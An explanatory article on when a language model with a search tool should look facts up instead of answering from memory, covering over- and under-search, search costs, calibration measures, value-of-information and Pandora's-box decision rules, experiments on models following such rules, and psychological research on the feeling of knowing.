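# When a language model with a search tool should look something up instead of answering from memory

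## The choice between memory and search

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Most of these chatbots can now answer a question either from what the model learned in training or from the results of a search engine query. The model chooses which to do for each question, unless the user asks for one or the other. The choice affects how long the answer takes, what it costs and how likely it is to be true.

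In everyday chat, language models still answer most messages without searching. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts. About 6% of ChatGPT's replies and under 3% of Claude's involved a search, and the share rose over time on all four services.

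*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) illustrates the choice with two questions. One asks which international agreement governs trade in conventional arms, and the other asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. If a user asks both a week after that date, the model can probably answer the first from memory, because the Arms Trade Treaty is in textbooks, but it should search for the second, because the answer appeared in one day's market report.

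### What a model holds in memory

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Predicting text about arms control requires getting the treaty's name right, so the weights come to encode that fact. *Parametric memory* is what a model can answer from its weights, without reading outside text. Unlike a database, it has no separate entry for the treaty with a source and date, and it returns no error when a fact is missing. A model that never saw the market report can still name gold or silver as fluently as it names the treaty.

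Every model also has a *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in early 2025 cannot have the metal price in memory, however large it is.

A model can still guess the answer to a question about events after its training cutoff. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave five commercial models, without a search tool, 200 four-option questions drawn from news of 17 and 18 November 2025. As far as the researchers knew, all five models had earlier cutoffs. When the models chose to answer, they were right 69 to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. In the question about a metal, for example, a price in rupees per 10 grams already narrows the options. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was in memory.

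### How a search call works

A language model cannot open a web page by itself. It only generates text, so a search begins as text in a fixed format, which other software recognises and acts on. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives a worked example about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The sequence runs as follows:

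1. The developer's request contains the user's question and a list of available tools, here one named `web_search`.
2. The model generates a structured block with the tool's name and a query: `{"query": "claude shannon birth date"}`.
3. Anthropic's servers run the search and return results, each with an address, a title, the page's age and its content.
4. The results enter the model's *context*, the text it reads before generating anything more. The model then writes an answer that cites the page, or issues another query.

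According to Anthropic, looking up a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. OpenAI offers a similar search tool, and its reasoning models can also open a page and look for a phrase in it.

The decision to search is thus a decision about what text to generate next, and instructions can influence it. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude searches for current prices, recent events and other changing information, and answers directly on established facts. By that rule, Claude should search for the metal question and answer the treaty question from memory. Shannon's birth date is also an established fact, and a strong model very probably has it in memory, yet the sample response uses one search and 6,039 input tokens to answer that question.

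Amani and colleagues tested how much instructions explain the differences in how often models search. They sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several OpenAI models, using search instructions that outsiders had reverse-engineered from OpenAI's products. With their own instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts and o4-mini on 634. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini still searched on 478, more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference came from the models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times on the same prompts.

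### Three actions and two errors

A model with a search tool can answer from memory, search, or *abstain*, which means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". For the metal question, abstaining is right only when no tool is available. With a tool, the model should search first, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan score an abstention without a search as a failure.

For some questions, no search will help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected three kinds in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*: questions with unknown answers (who will be US president in 2075), questions with a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) and questions that leave out a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which may be the country or the US state). A good reply declines to answer the first kind, corrects the premise of the second and asks what the user meant by the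 third.

Where an answer does exist, need and action combine in four ways:

| | The model searches | The model answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Search needed** (the metal price) | Right choice: the model can read the market report | *Under-search*: the model guesses a metal |
| **Search not needed** (the treaty) | *Over-search*: the model pays for a fact it already had | Right choice: a fast, correct answer |

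Over-search is searching when it does not improve the answer, and under-search is answering from memory when a search would have improved it. Researchers define the terms slightly differently. Xie and colleagues identify over-search from totals, as the point where further searches use more resources but add almost no correct responses. *Search Wisely* (2025) applies the terms to single steps of a longer task. A search step is over-search if the model could have derived the result from its memory and the earlier steps, and a step without search is under-search whenever its result is wrong. The second test is too broad for some purposes because it includes errors that no search would have fixed.

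The table also leaves out cases where a model needs help but search doesn't provide it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish *need*, how far a model falls short without search, from *gain*, the change in quality when it searches, which they call utility. Gain can be negative, but it can't exceed need, because a perfect answer leaves nothing to improve. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, once with search and once without. Without search, 350 descriptions fell short and 150 were accurate. Search moved 154 of the first group into a higher band of accuracy and 48 of the second into a lower one.

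### What each error costs

Over-search costs money. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches and bills the returned text as input tokens, both during the search and in later turns. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, put the search fees for four OpenAI and Anthropic models at about one cent per question. That is trivial for a single question, but the fees rise with the number of searches. Xie and colleagues compute a cost per correct response by adding the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search, then dividing by the number of correct responses. Access to search doubled the average across nine models, from 382 to 765. For OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which is built for long investigations, the figure reached 38,900.

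Searching also takes time. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured a median of about six seconds to fetch and process one web page, and found that web access took up to 53.7% of their system's running time. In the system described in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026), a Google search took about 80 seconds on average, compared with three seconds for a model call. Both systems follow links from page to page, so looking up a treaty's name should take less time.

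The third drawback of search is that it can return misleading text. Kale compared Claude Haiku 4.5's answers with and without search on questions about facts from before the training cutoff. Where the model chose to search, searching turned 33 of its 243 correct answers wrong and 295 wrong answers right. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Web pages mostly record what people know and seldom mention that something is unknown. GPT-4o-mini correctly abstained on 18% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved document appeared to support an answer, and on 91% when every document pointed to there being no answer.

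The main harm of searching too little is a false answer that looks like a true one. Kale asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training cutoffs. Every answer that a model gave without searching was wrong. A user can't tell that such an answer is wrong without doing the search the model skipped.

Greater knowledge does not remove this problem. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, adds to a model's net score for correct answers, subtracts for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or more than half of those it did not get right. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, that share was 4%, so it held back more reliably when it did not know,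 although it knew less overall.

A search costs a cent and takes a few seconds, which seems minor compared with giving a false answer. Whether the search is worthwhile also depends on how likely the model's memory is to be wrong and how much the error would matter.

### The same question, different models

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* that whether a question needs a search depends on the model as well as the question. They ask a model each question ten times without tools, and count a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers are correct. The standard is strict, since a model that gets nine out of ten right still counts as needing the tool, but it has the merit of being based on the model's actual performance.

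In a test of four small open models, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. Each of the four models needed search for between 215 and 256 of 817 factual questions, but they did not all fail on the same ones. A list of questions that need search, made for one model, would therefore have been partly wrong for the others.

Stronger models can answer from memory more often. In the entity task of Wu and colleagues, always searching raised the score of Google's Gemma3-27B from 0.60 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only from 0.85 to 0.86. GPT-5.5 could still have gained from searching selectively. If it had known in advance which searches would help, it could have reached 0.94 by searching on 39% of the entities.

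A model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the questions it answers reliably from parametric memory and those it does not. Each example question can fall on either side, depending on the model. A very small model may get the treaty question wrong, and a model trained in 2026 may have read the market report.

### Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

A model cannot check its answer against the truth before deciding whether to search. At best, it can estimate its chance of being right. *Calibration* is how closely such estimates match how often the model is actually right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory, stating 90% confidence on 50 of them and 60% on the other 50. If it is well calibrated, about 45 answers in the first group and 30 in the second will be correct. If only 40 and 20 are correct, the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first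 group and 20 in the second.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes such gaps in one number. It is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.15, where zero is perfect. Kale measured an ECE of 0.08 to 0.14 for four commercial models answering without search. With search available, Kale reports higher values, including a rise from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5, and attributes them to overconfidence. That explanation cannot hold for the full question set, because GPT-5 answered 91% of it correctly and would have an ECE of only 0.09 even if it always claimed certainty.

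*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The model in the example scores about 0.71.

AUROC often matters more than ECE for deciding when to search. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. Its confidence is accurate on average, but it is the same for the treaty and the metal price, so it can't help the model decide which one to look up.

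## When a search is worth its cost

Decision theorists worked out how to price information long before language models existed. In 1966 Ronald Howard, an American engineer, considered a construction company preparing a sealed bid for a contract. How much should the company pay to learn the lowest rival bid first? Howard compared the profit the company can expect if it learns the rival bid and then chooses its own with the profit it can expect from the best bid it could make now. The difference is the *value of information*:

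value of information = expected payoff of the best action after learning − expected payoff of the best action now

If the information costs less than this, it is worth buying.

The same calculation works for the question about the metal price in New Delhi. Suppose a model that has not seen the market report gives gold a 60% chance and silver 40%, and a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing. Answering "gold" now has an expected score of 0.6. Reading the report would settle the question and raise the expected score to 1, so reading it is worth 0.4 points.

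A vaguer source can be worth nothing. Suppose an article on jewellery sales has a one-in-five chance of raising the probability of gold to 80% and otherwise lowers it to 55%. The model would answer "gold" either way, so its expected score stays at 0.6. Reading the article would change the model's confidence but not its answer, and information has value only if it might change a decision.

The formula can also be applied to questions a model could ask its user. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the model ask only when the expected improvement outweighs the interruption. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

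### Search, answer or abstain

For a single search, the decision depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the model's answer from memory is right
- *q*, the chance that its answer is right after a search
- *k*, the cost of the search
- *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer

A right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, so *k* and *c* are measured in units of one right answer. The expected scores are then:

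- Answer from memory: p − (1 − p)c, which equals p(1 + c) − c
- Search, then answer: q(1 + c) − c − k
- Abstain: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the rule. Searching beats answering from memory when

(q − p)(1 + c) > k

The first factor is how much searching improves accuracy. The second is the value of turning a wrong answer into a right one, which is the point earned plus the penalty avoided.

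Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right from memory and a 90% chance after a search, and each search deducts 0.25 from its score. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the improved accuracy adds only 0.2 to the expected score, so the model should answer from memory. With a penalty of 3, it adds 0.8, well above the deduction, so the model should search. The table gives the expected score of each action for these and two other penalties.

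| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer from memory | Search, then answer | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 | Answer from memory |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 | Search |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | Search |
| 9 | −2.00 | −0.25 | 0 | Abstain |

A sensible search policy can't depend on the model's confidence alone. At 70% confidence, it may be reasonable for the model to answer a trivia question from memory but to search before answering a question about a drug dose.

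A cost of 0.25 is also high by current standards. Kale measured a fee of about one cent per question, so *k* would be 0.25 only if a right answer were worth about four cents. If a right answer is worth a dollar, *k* is 0.01, and with no penalty for errors a search is worthwhile once it improves accuracy by more than one percentage point. With a penalty of 3, that threshold falls to a quarter of a point. In ordinary use, then, the fee should seldom be the reason not to search. Waiting time can matter more, for instance in a spoken conversation, and so can the risk that the search makes the answer worse.

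#### When to say "I don't know"

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an item. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct decision and something in between for a refusal. The system should refuse whenever its most likely answer has a probability no higher than 1 minus the penalty for refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.2 penalty for refusing, where the system should answer only if that probability is above 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the penalty for refusing can differ from case to case.

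In the scoring used here, Chow's rule says to answer from memory rather than abstain when p(1 + c) − c is above zero, or

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75. The model in the example has a confidence of 0.70, so without a search tool it should abstain. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess is at least as good as abstaining.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose putting this threshold into test instructions. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points for t = 0.75. They call a model *behaviorally calibrated* if, whatever the threshold, it abstains on exactly the questions where its chance of being right is below that threshold. It is hard to train a model to do this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence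 Targets* (2026) reports that one earlier training method failed to make models behave differently when the threshold changed.

The simple rule leaves out the option to abstain after a search. Suppose the 90% accuracy after searching averages two cases: in 80% of searches the model finds a clear page and is then right 99% of the time, and in the other 20% it finds nothing useful and is right 54% of the time. With a penalty of 3, always answering after the search has an expected score of 0.35, as in the table, but abstaining when the search finds nothing useful raises the score to 0.52. With a penalty of 9, abstaining in those cases raises it from −0.25 to 0.47, so searching becomes the best action in the last row too. A model that can tell a useful page from a useless one should therefore search more often than the simple rule implies, especially when the penalty for errors is high.

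#### What happens when the estimates are wrong

To decide whether to search, a model only needs to estimate whether its chance of being right is above a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the difference between 88% and 96% doesn't affect the decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. This is easier than full calibration, but a small error near the threshold, or a large one anywhere, can still lead to the wrong choice.

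Suppose the model with a 70% chance of being right estimates that chance at 88%. With a penalty of 3, it calculates that a search would add only 0.08 to its expected score, which is less than the cost of 0.25. It also calculates an expected score of 0.52 for answering from memory, so it answers. Its true expected score is −0.20, compared with 0.35 for searching. Overconfidence therefore makes a model search too little, even if it applies the rule perfectly. Underconfidence has the opposite effect.

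### Why free information can still do harm

If a search took no time or money, the model should search whenever *q* is higher than *p*. For an ideal reasoner, *q* is never lower than *p*, because a reasoner that has read a web page still has everything it had in memory. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

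Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets the proof out in a few lines. Consider an agent that must choose an action and can first make a free observation. For each possible observation *e* and action *a*, let g(e, a) be the probability of *e* multiplied by the expected payoff of *a* if *e* occurs. An agent that acts now must choose one action for all cases, and can expect

max over a of [ sum over e of g(e, a) ]

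An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each observation, and can expect

sum over e of [ max over a of g(e, a) ]

Leaving aside the time and money a search takes, an agent's expected payoff from looking before it acts can't be lower than from acting without looking, because it could always choose the same action whatever it saw. The expected payoff is higher if some observation would lead the agent to a better choice.

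The result holds even for unreliable sources, as long as the agent gives each page the right weight. Skyrms describes Paul Graves's extension of it to observations that only make a claim more probable, as web pages usually do. The result is about what the agent can expect before it looks, so even an ideal reasoner can read a misleading page and get a particular question wrong.

Skyrms lists the conditions under which the proof holds. Looking must not alter the situation, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in the prisoner's brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Even a free experiment is a bad idea for that prisoner.

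A language model can also fail the same condition by trusting what it reads too much. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of naming the arms treaty correctly from memory, and 10% of the pages it might retrieve name the wrong agreement. If it always copies the page's answer, its accuracy falls to 90%. An ideal reasoner that knew both figures would keep its own answer when the two disagreed, so searching would not lower its accuracy.

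Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* that a search can't increase an ideal reasoner's expected uncertainty about the answer. They add that real models are imperfect at revising their beliefs, so misleading text can leave them more uncertain. But a rise in uncertainty on one question is weak evidence that a model misread what it found, because a good page that contradicts a mistaken memory should also make the model less sure.

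Lower uncertainty is not always an improvement either, since a model may become certain of a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the benefit of a search by how much it raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In the rule's terms, this means comparing *q* with *p*, which requires knowing the correct answer.

A model can get wrong answers from a reliable tool by using it badly. Wu and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3.2-3B a calculator for word problems with large numbers. It scored 0.14 when they limited it to using the calculator on 20% of the problems, and 0.02 when it had no limit and used the calculator on 97% of them. The calculator made no arithmetic mistakes, but the model often failed to use it properly.

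### Need sets a ceiling on gain

Since *q* is at most 1, the gain, q − p, can't exceed the need, 1 − p. Putting this into the rule gives a test that requires no knowledge of the search engine. A search can be worth its cost only if

(1 − p)(1 + c) > k

If a search has a cost of 0.25 and a wrong answer has no penalty, a model that is more than 75% likely to be right from memory should not search, however good the search engine is. With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to about 94%.

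The test works in only one direction, because high need doesn't guarantee a large gain. Wu and colleagues point out that need depends only on the model and the question, whereas gain also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. They found gain much harder to predict.

The difference matters most when searches are limited. If a model may make at most *K* searches for a set of questions, it should search for the *K* questions with the largest gains, or only those with positive gains if there are fewer than *K*. The made-up example below has four questions.

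| Question | Right from memory | Right after search | Need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arms treaty | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| The metal price | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| The founding year of a mid-sized firm | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The name of a medieval miller's wife | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

With two searches, the model should look up the metal and the firm, for a total gain of 0.75. If it chose by need, it would look up the miller's wife and the metal, for a total gain of 0.65. Need is still a fair guide here, because it keeps the model from wasting a search on the treaty.

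This way of spending a budget assumes that errors are equally harmful on every question. If the stakes differ, each gain has to be multiplied by its own 1 + c, and a small gain on a medical question may outrank a large one on trivia. It also assumes that the model has all the questions at the start. In a conversation they arrive one at a time, so a practical system would have to set a minimum gain and search whenever the expected gain exceeds it. A smaller budget would raise that minimum, as would a higher price per search.

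Wu and colleagues compare real models with the best possible choice of when to search, which they compute in hindsight by running each question with and without search and keeping the better result. This benchmark is somewhat too high. GPT-5.5's answers vary randomly from run to run, so part of the gap between its actual score and the 0.94 they give as its ceiling comes from picking the luckier of two attempts, which no method of deciding in advance could do.

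### Several searches and Pandora's box

Many questions take more than one search, and the model must decide after each result whether to continue. The classic treatment of this kind of problem, now known as *Pandora's box*, is the economist Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Pandora faces several closed boxes, each representing a source. She knows the fee for opening each box and the probabilities of the prizes it might contain. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

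The number of possible strategies is enormous, because each decision could depend on everything found so far. Weitzman proved that a simple one is optimal. It gives each box a *reservation value*, which is the prize Pandora would already have to hold for opening the box to be exactly break-even. For a box with fee *k* and unknown prize *V*, it is the number *r* that satisfies

expected value of max(V − r, 0) = k

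The left side is how much Pandora can expect to improve on *r* by opening the box. If she holds less than *r*, the expected improvement exceeds the fee. Pandora should open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop as soon as her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Each value depends on that box alone, so she can fix the order before she starts, as the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) emphasises, and the prizes she finds affect only when she stops.

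The best order for searching sources can be surprising. Suppose a researcher can consult a specialist archive or a news index, each for a fee of 9. The archive has a 30% chance of holding a document worth 100 and otherwise holds nothing. The index has a 90% chance of holding one worth 60.

- Archive: 0.3 × (100 − r) = 9, so r = 70
- News index: 0.9 × (60 − r) = 9, so r = 50

If the researcher can use only one source, the index is the better choice, with an expected profit of 45 compared with 21 for the archive. But if both are available, the researcher should open the archive first and turn to the index only if the document isn't there. This order yields 52.5 on average, compared with 49.8 for starting with the index and making the best choice after that.

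For a model that searches the web, the stopping rule applies better than the exact formula. The model should stop when its current answer is better than what it could expect from any further search, after costs. But several of Weitzman's assumptions fail. The prizes may not be independent, since two news sites may have copied the same agency report. A prize in hand may also lose its value when a new page casts doubt on an answer that seemed safe. Pandora can open any box at any time, but a model has to find a link before it can follow it. *Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) studies versions in which only some sequences are possible. Pandora also keeps only one prize, while a comparison of two products needs facts about both. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) examines for which other goals a rule this simple would remain optimal.

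Answering from memory is like taking home one of Pandora's boxes unopened. Weitzman's model doesn't allow this, but *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) does. Pandora then saves the fee for opening the box, but the prize may be smaller than she hoped. With this option, the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop can both differ from Weitzman's.

### Can a language model follow the rule?

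In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether a language model can make these comparisons for itself. They first estimated the relevant probabilities outside the model's reasoning, then put them in its prompt and let it decide. They tested this method on Qwen3-8B, which can write out its reasoning before it acts.

#### Three boxes and one prize

The first test is a variant of Pandora's box. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each step the model either guesses a box, which ends the game, or checks one. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.2, a correct guess after one check is worth 0.2, and after two checks 0.04.

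Ding and colleagues summarise the best policy as guessing when the likeliest box has a probability above the discount, and otherwise checking that box. Their appendix gives the exact rule, which also counts what the model could still win if the box turned out to be empty. Let *m* be the probability of the likeliest box and *W* the value of playing on without it. The model should guess when

m ≥ discount × (m + (1 − m) × W)

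The short rule and the exact rule can give different answers. In one of the paper's examples, the boxes have probabilities of 68%, 28% and 4%, and the discount is 0.7. Under the short rule, the model should check the most likely box, because 0.68 is below 0.7. The exact rule also uses the odds after a failed check. If the most likely box is empty, the second has an 87.5% chance of holding the prize, so checking is worth 0.7 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875), or 0.672. Guessing right away is worth 0.68, which is slightly better. The paper scores the model against the exact rule.

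Over 100 games, Qwen3-8B followed the optimal policy in 23% when it did not have the probabilities and in 94% when it did. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the maximum of 0.649. The 23% is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, since nobody could play optimally without the probabilities, and in one published example the model sensibly treated the boxes as equally likely. The effect of switching off written reasoning is better evidence, because the model still had the probabilities but matched the optimal policy in only 20% of games. A small model can evidently do the arithmetic if it has the probabilities and can reason in writing.

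#### Questions with an optional search

The second test is closer to the subject here. The model answered 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, and could make one search of a document collection before each answer. A right answer from memory earned 1 point, and a right answer after a search earned only the discount, which varied from 0.10 to 0.65. Wrong answers carried no penalty. Searching therefore pays when

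q × discount ≥ p

Unlike the fixed fee *k*, a discount applies only if the answer is right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right from memory and a 90% chance after a search, searching is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.78.

Ding and colleagues estimated *q* once for all questions. To estimate *p*, they asked the model how confident it was on each question and corrected the stated confidence with *isotonic regression*, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy on a separate set of questions and fits a curve that never slopes downward. If the model is right on 25% of the questions where it states 90%, the corrected figure is 25%. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The model answered about 23% of the questions correctly from memory, so with an error of 0.618, its stated confidence must have averaged around 84%.

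| Policy | Share of questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model decides, without written reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with written reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Same, with calibrated confidence in the prompt | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

Letting the model reason before it chose raised the reward per question from 0.244 to 0.283. Giving it its calibrated confidence as well produced the best reward, but added only 0.010 points per question, or 3.5%. With 1,000 questions, a difference that small might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

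Given the average accuracies in the table, searching and answering from memory earn the same reward at a discount of about 0.39. A policy that searched above that figure and answered from memory below it, whatever the question, would earn a reward of about 0.26. The model did better than this without any help, so it must have had some sense of which answers it knew. Ding and colleagues report that it usually answered if it could produce a plausible candidate and searched otherwise, with little attention to the discount.

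Calibration may have added so little because isotonic regression corrects the model's confidence scores but never reverses how they rank any two questions. It therefore improves ECE much more than AUROC.

The test's search penalties are also artificial. With discounts between 0.10 and 0.65, searching removes at least a third of the value of a right answer. At a discount of 0.95, always searching would earn 0.55, while never searching would still earn only 0.23. Under ordinary penalties, it would be sensible for a model this small to search nearly every time on questions this obscure.

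#### Does training remove the need for the numbers?

In a third test, Ding and colleagues examined whether a model could learn the trade-off by itself through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. The model had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns. It could test one detail of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked. Both actions reduced the reward, by amounts that varied from task to task. The file's name held clues to the format, and a small separate program learned to turn those clues into probabilities.

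Reinforcement learning alone raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the resulting model tested the format before running any code in every task, even when running the code cost less. Training with the probabilities in the prompt gave an average reward of 0.268 and a model that adjusted its approach to the costs. Its advantage was statistically significant only where running code cost no more than a test. Where code cost two or four times as much, testing first was a good approach anyway, and the two models did about equally well.

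The quality of the probabilities mattered too. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with an even spread over all formats, the reward fell to 0.251, slightly below that of the model trained without probabilities. When they supplied probabilities that were confidently wrong, it fell to 0.203.

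## How people sense what they know and when they look things up

To apply the rule for searching, a model must estimate *p*, its chance of answering correctly from memory. People need a similar estimate to decide whether to look something up. Someone who can't recall the name of the arms treaty may still feel sure they learned it. Psychologists call this the *feeling of knowing*, a judgement that an answer is in memory even though the person can't recall it now. Its strongest form is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which the answer seems about to come to mind.

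### How accurate the feeling is

The first experiments on the accuracy of this feeling came from Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. The procedure, which dozens of later studies adopted, has three steps:

1. **Recall.** The participant tries to answer general knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. Only the questions the participant fails go on to the next step.
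2. **Judgement.** For each failed question, the participant predicts whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it.
3. **Recognition.** The participant takes a multiple-choice test on the same questions. For the planet, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

The last step works because people can often recognise an answer they can't produce. If the feeling of knowing is accurate, participants should pick Jupiter more often when they predicted they would. Hart tested 22 people in one experiment and 16 in another, and concluded that the feeling was "a relatively accurate indicator of memory storage".

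In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) gave 36 Israeli psychology students 95 general knowledge questions. The students wrote down an answer if they had one, then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, from 25% (pure guessing) to 100%. On questions they had left blank, when their feeling of knowing was strong, their average estimate was 92% and they later picked the right option 64% of the time. When the feeling was weak, their average estimate was 51% and they were right 44% of the time. Students were right more often when the feeling was strong, but they were also badly overconfident in those cases.

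#### Gamma

Psychologists usually summarise this kind of accuracy with a correlation called *gamma*. It uses pairs of questions that differ in both the strength of the feeling and the result of the recognition test. A pair is concordant if the person recognised the answer to the question with the stronger feeling and missed the other one, and discordant if the reverse happened.

gamma = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

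A gamma of 1 means that the feeling always ranked such pairs correctly, 0 means that it was no better than chance, and −1 means that it was always backwards. Suppose a person fails to recall 20 answers and then takes the recognition test:

| | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong feeling of knowing** | 6 | 4 |
| **Weak feeling of knowing** | 4 | 6 |

There are 6 × 6 = 36 concordant pairs and 4 × 4 = 16 discordant ones, so gamma is 20/52, or 0.38.

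Gamma is closely related to AUROC, but it ignores ties, whereas AUROC counts each tie as half a success. Here 48 pairs of a recognised and an unrecognised answer are tied, because the person had the same feeling about both questions, and AUROC is only 0.60. Without ties, a gamma of 0.38 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.69. Neither measure reflects overconfidence. A person could claim a 90% chance of being right on some questions and 80% on others, be right on only half of the first group and a quarter of the second, and still have a fairly high gamma.

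Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the standard finding that these judgments are reliably more accurate than chance but far from perfect. In their first experiment, 32 American students answered questions until each had missed 21. The students then ranked the missed questions by repeatedly choosing, from sets of three, the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise. The average gamma was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.43), compared with 0.39 for the blank answers in Koriat's experiment.

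Some of the inaccuracy comes from the recognition test, because a person can pick the right option by luck or by ruling out the others. The students in the 1984 experiment chose correctly from four options 49% of the time. If they guessed blindly whenever they did not know, they recognised only about 32% of the answers and guessed the other 17% correctly.

Nelson and colleagues therefore also used a test without wrong options. They flashed the correct answer on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then for slightly longer each time until the student could read it. Students tended to need fewer flashes when their feeling of knowing was stronger. The correlation was weak (a gamma of −0.16), but it suggests that the feeling reflects more than skill at multiple-choice tests.

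### Three explanations of the feeling

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for how people judge whether they know something they can't recall. Each implies a different kind of *illusion of knowing*, in which a person feels sure they know an answer that is not in their memory.

| Explanation | What produces the feeling | When an illusion should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | A check of whether the answer is stored | When the check goes wrong, which could happen on any question |
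| Cue familiarity | How familiar the question's words are | When the words are familiar but the person never learned the answer |
| Accessibility | How much comes to mind while trying to answer | When a lot comes to mind but most of it is wrong |

#### Direct access to memory

Hart thought the mind has a monitor that can detect whether an answer is stored before the person retrieves it. Koriat compares this to a computer that checks a directory for a file's name before trying to open the file. Such a monitor would save effort, since a person could immediately give up on retrieving an answer that isn't stored.

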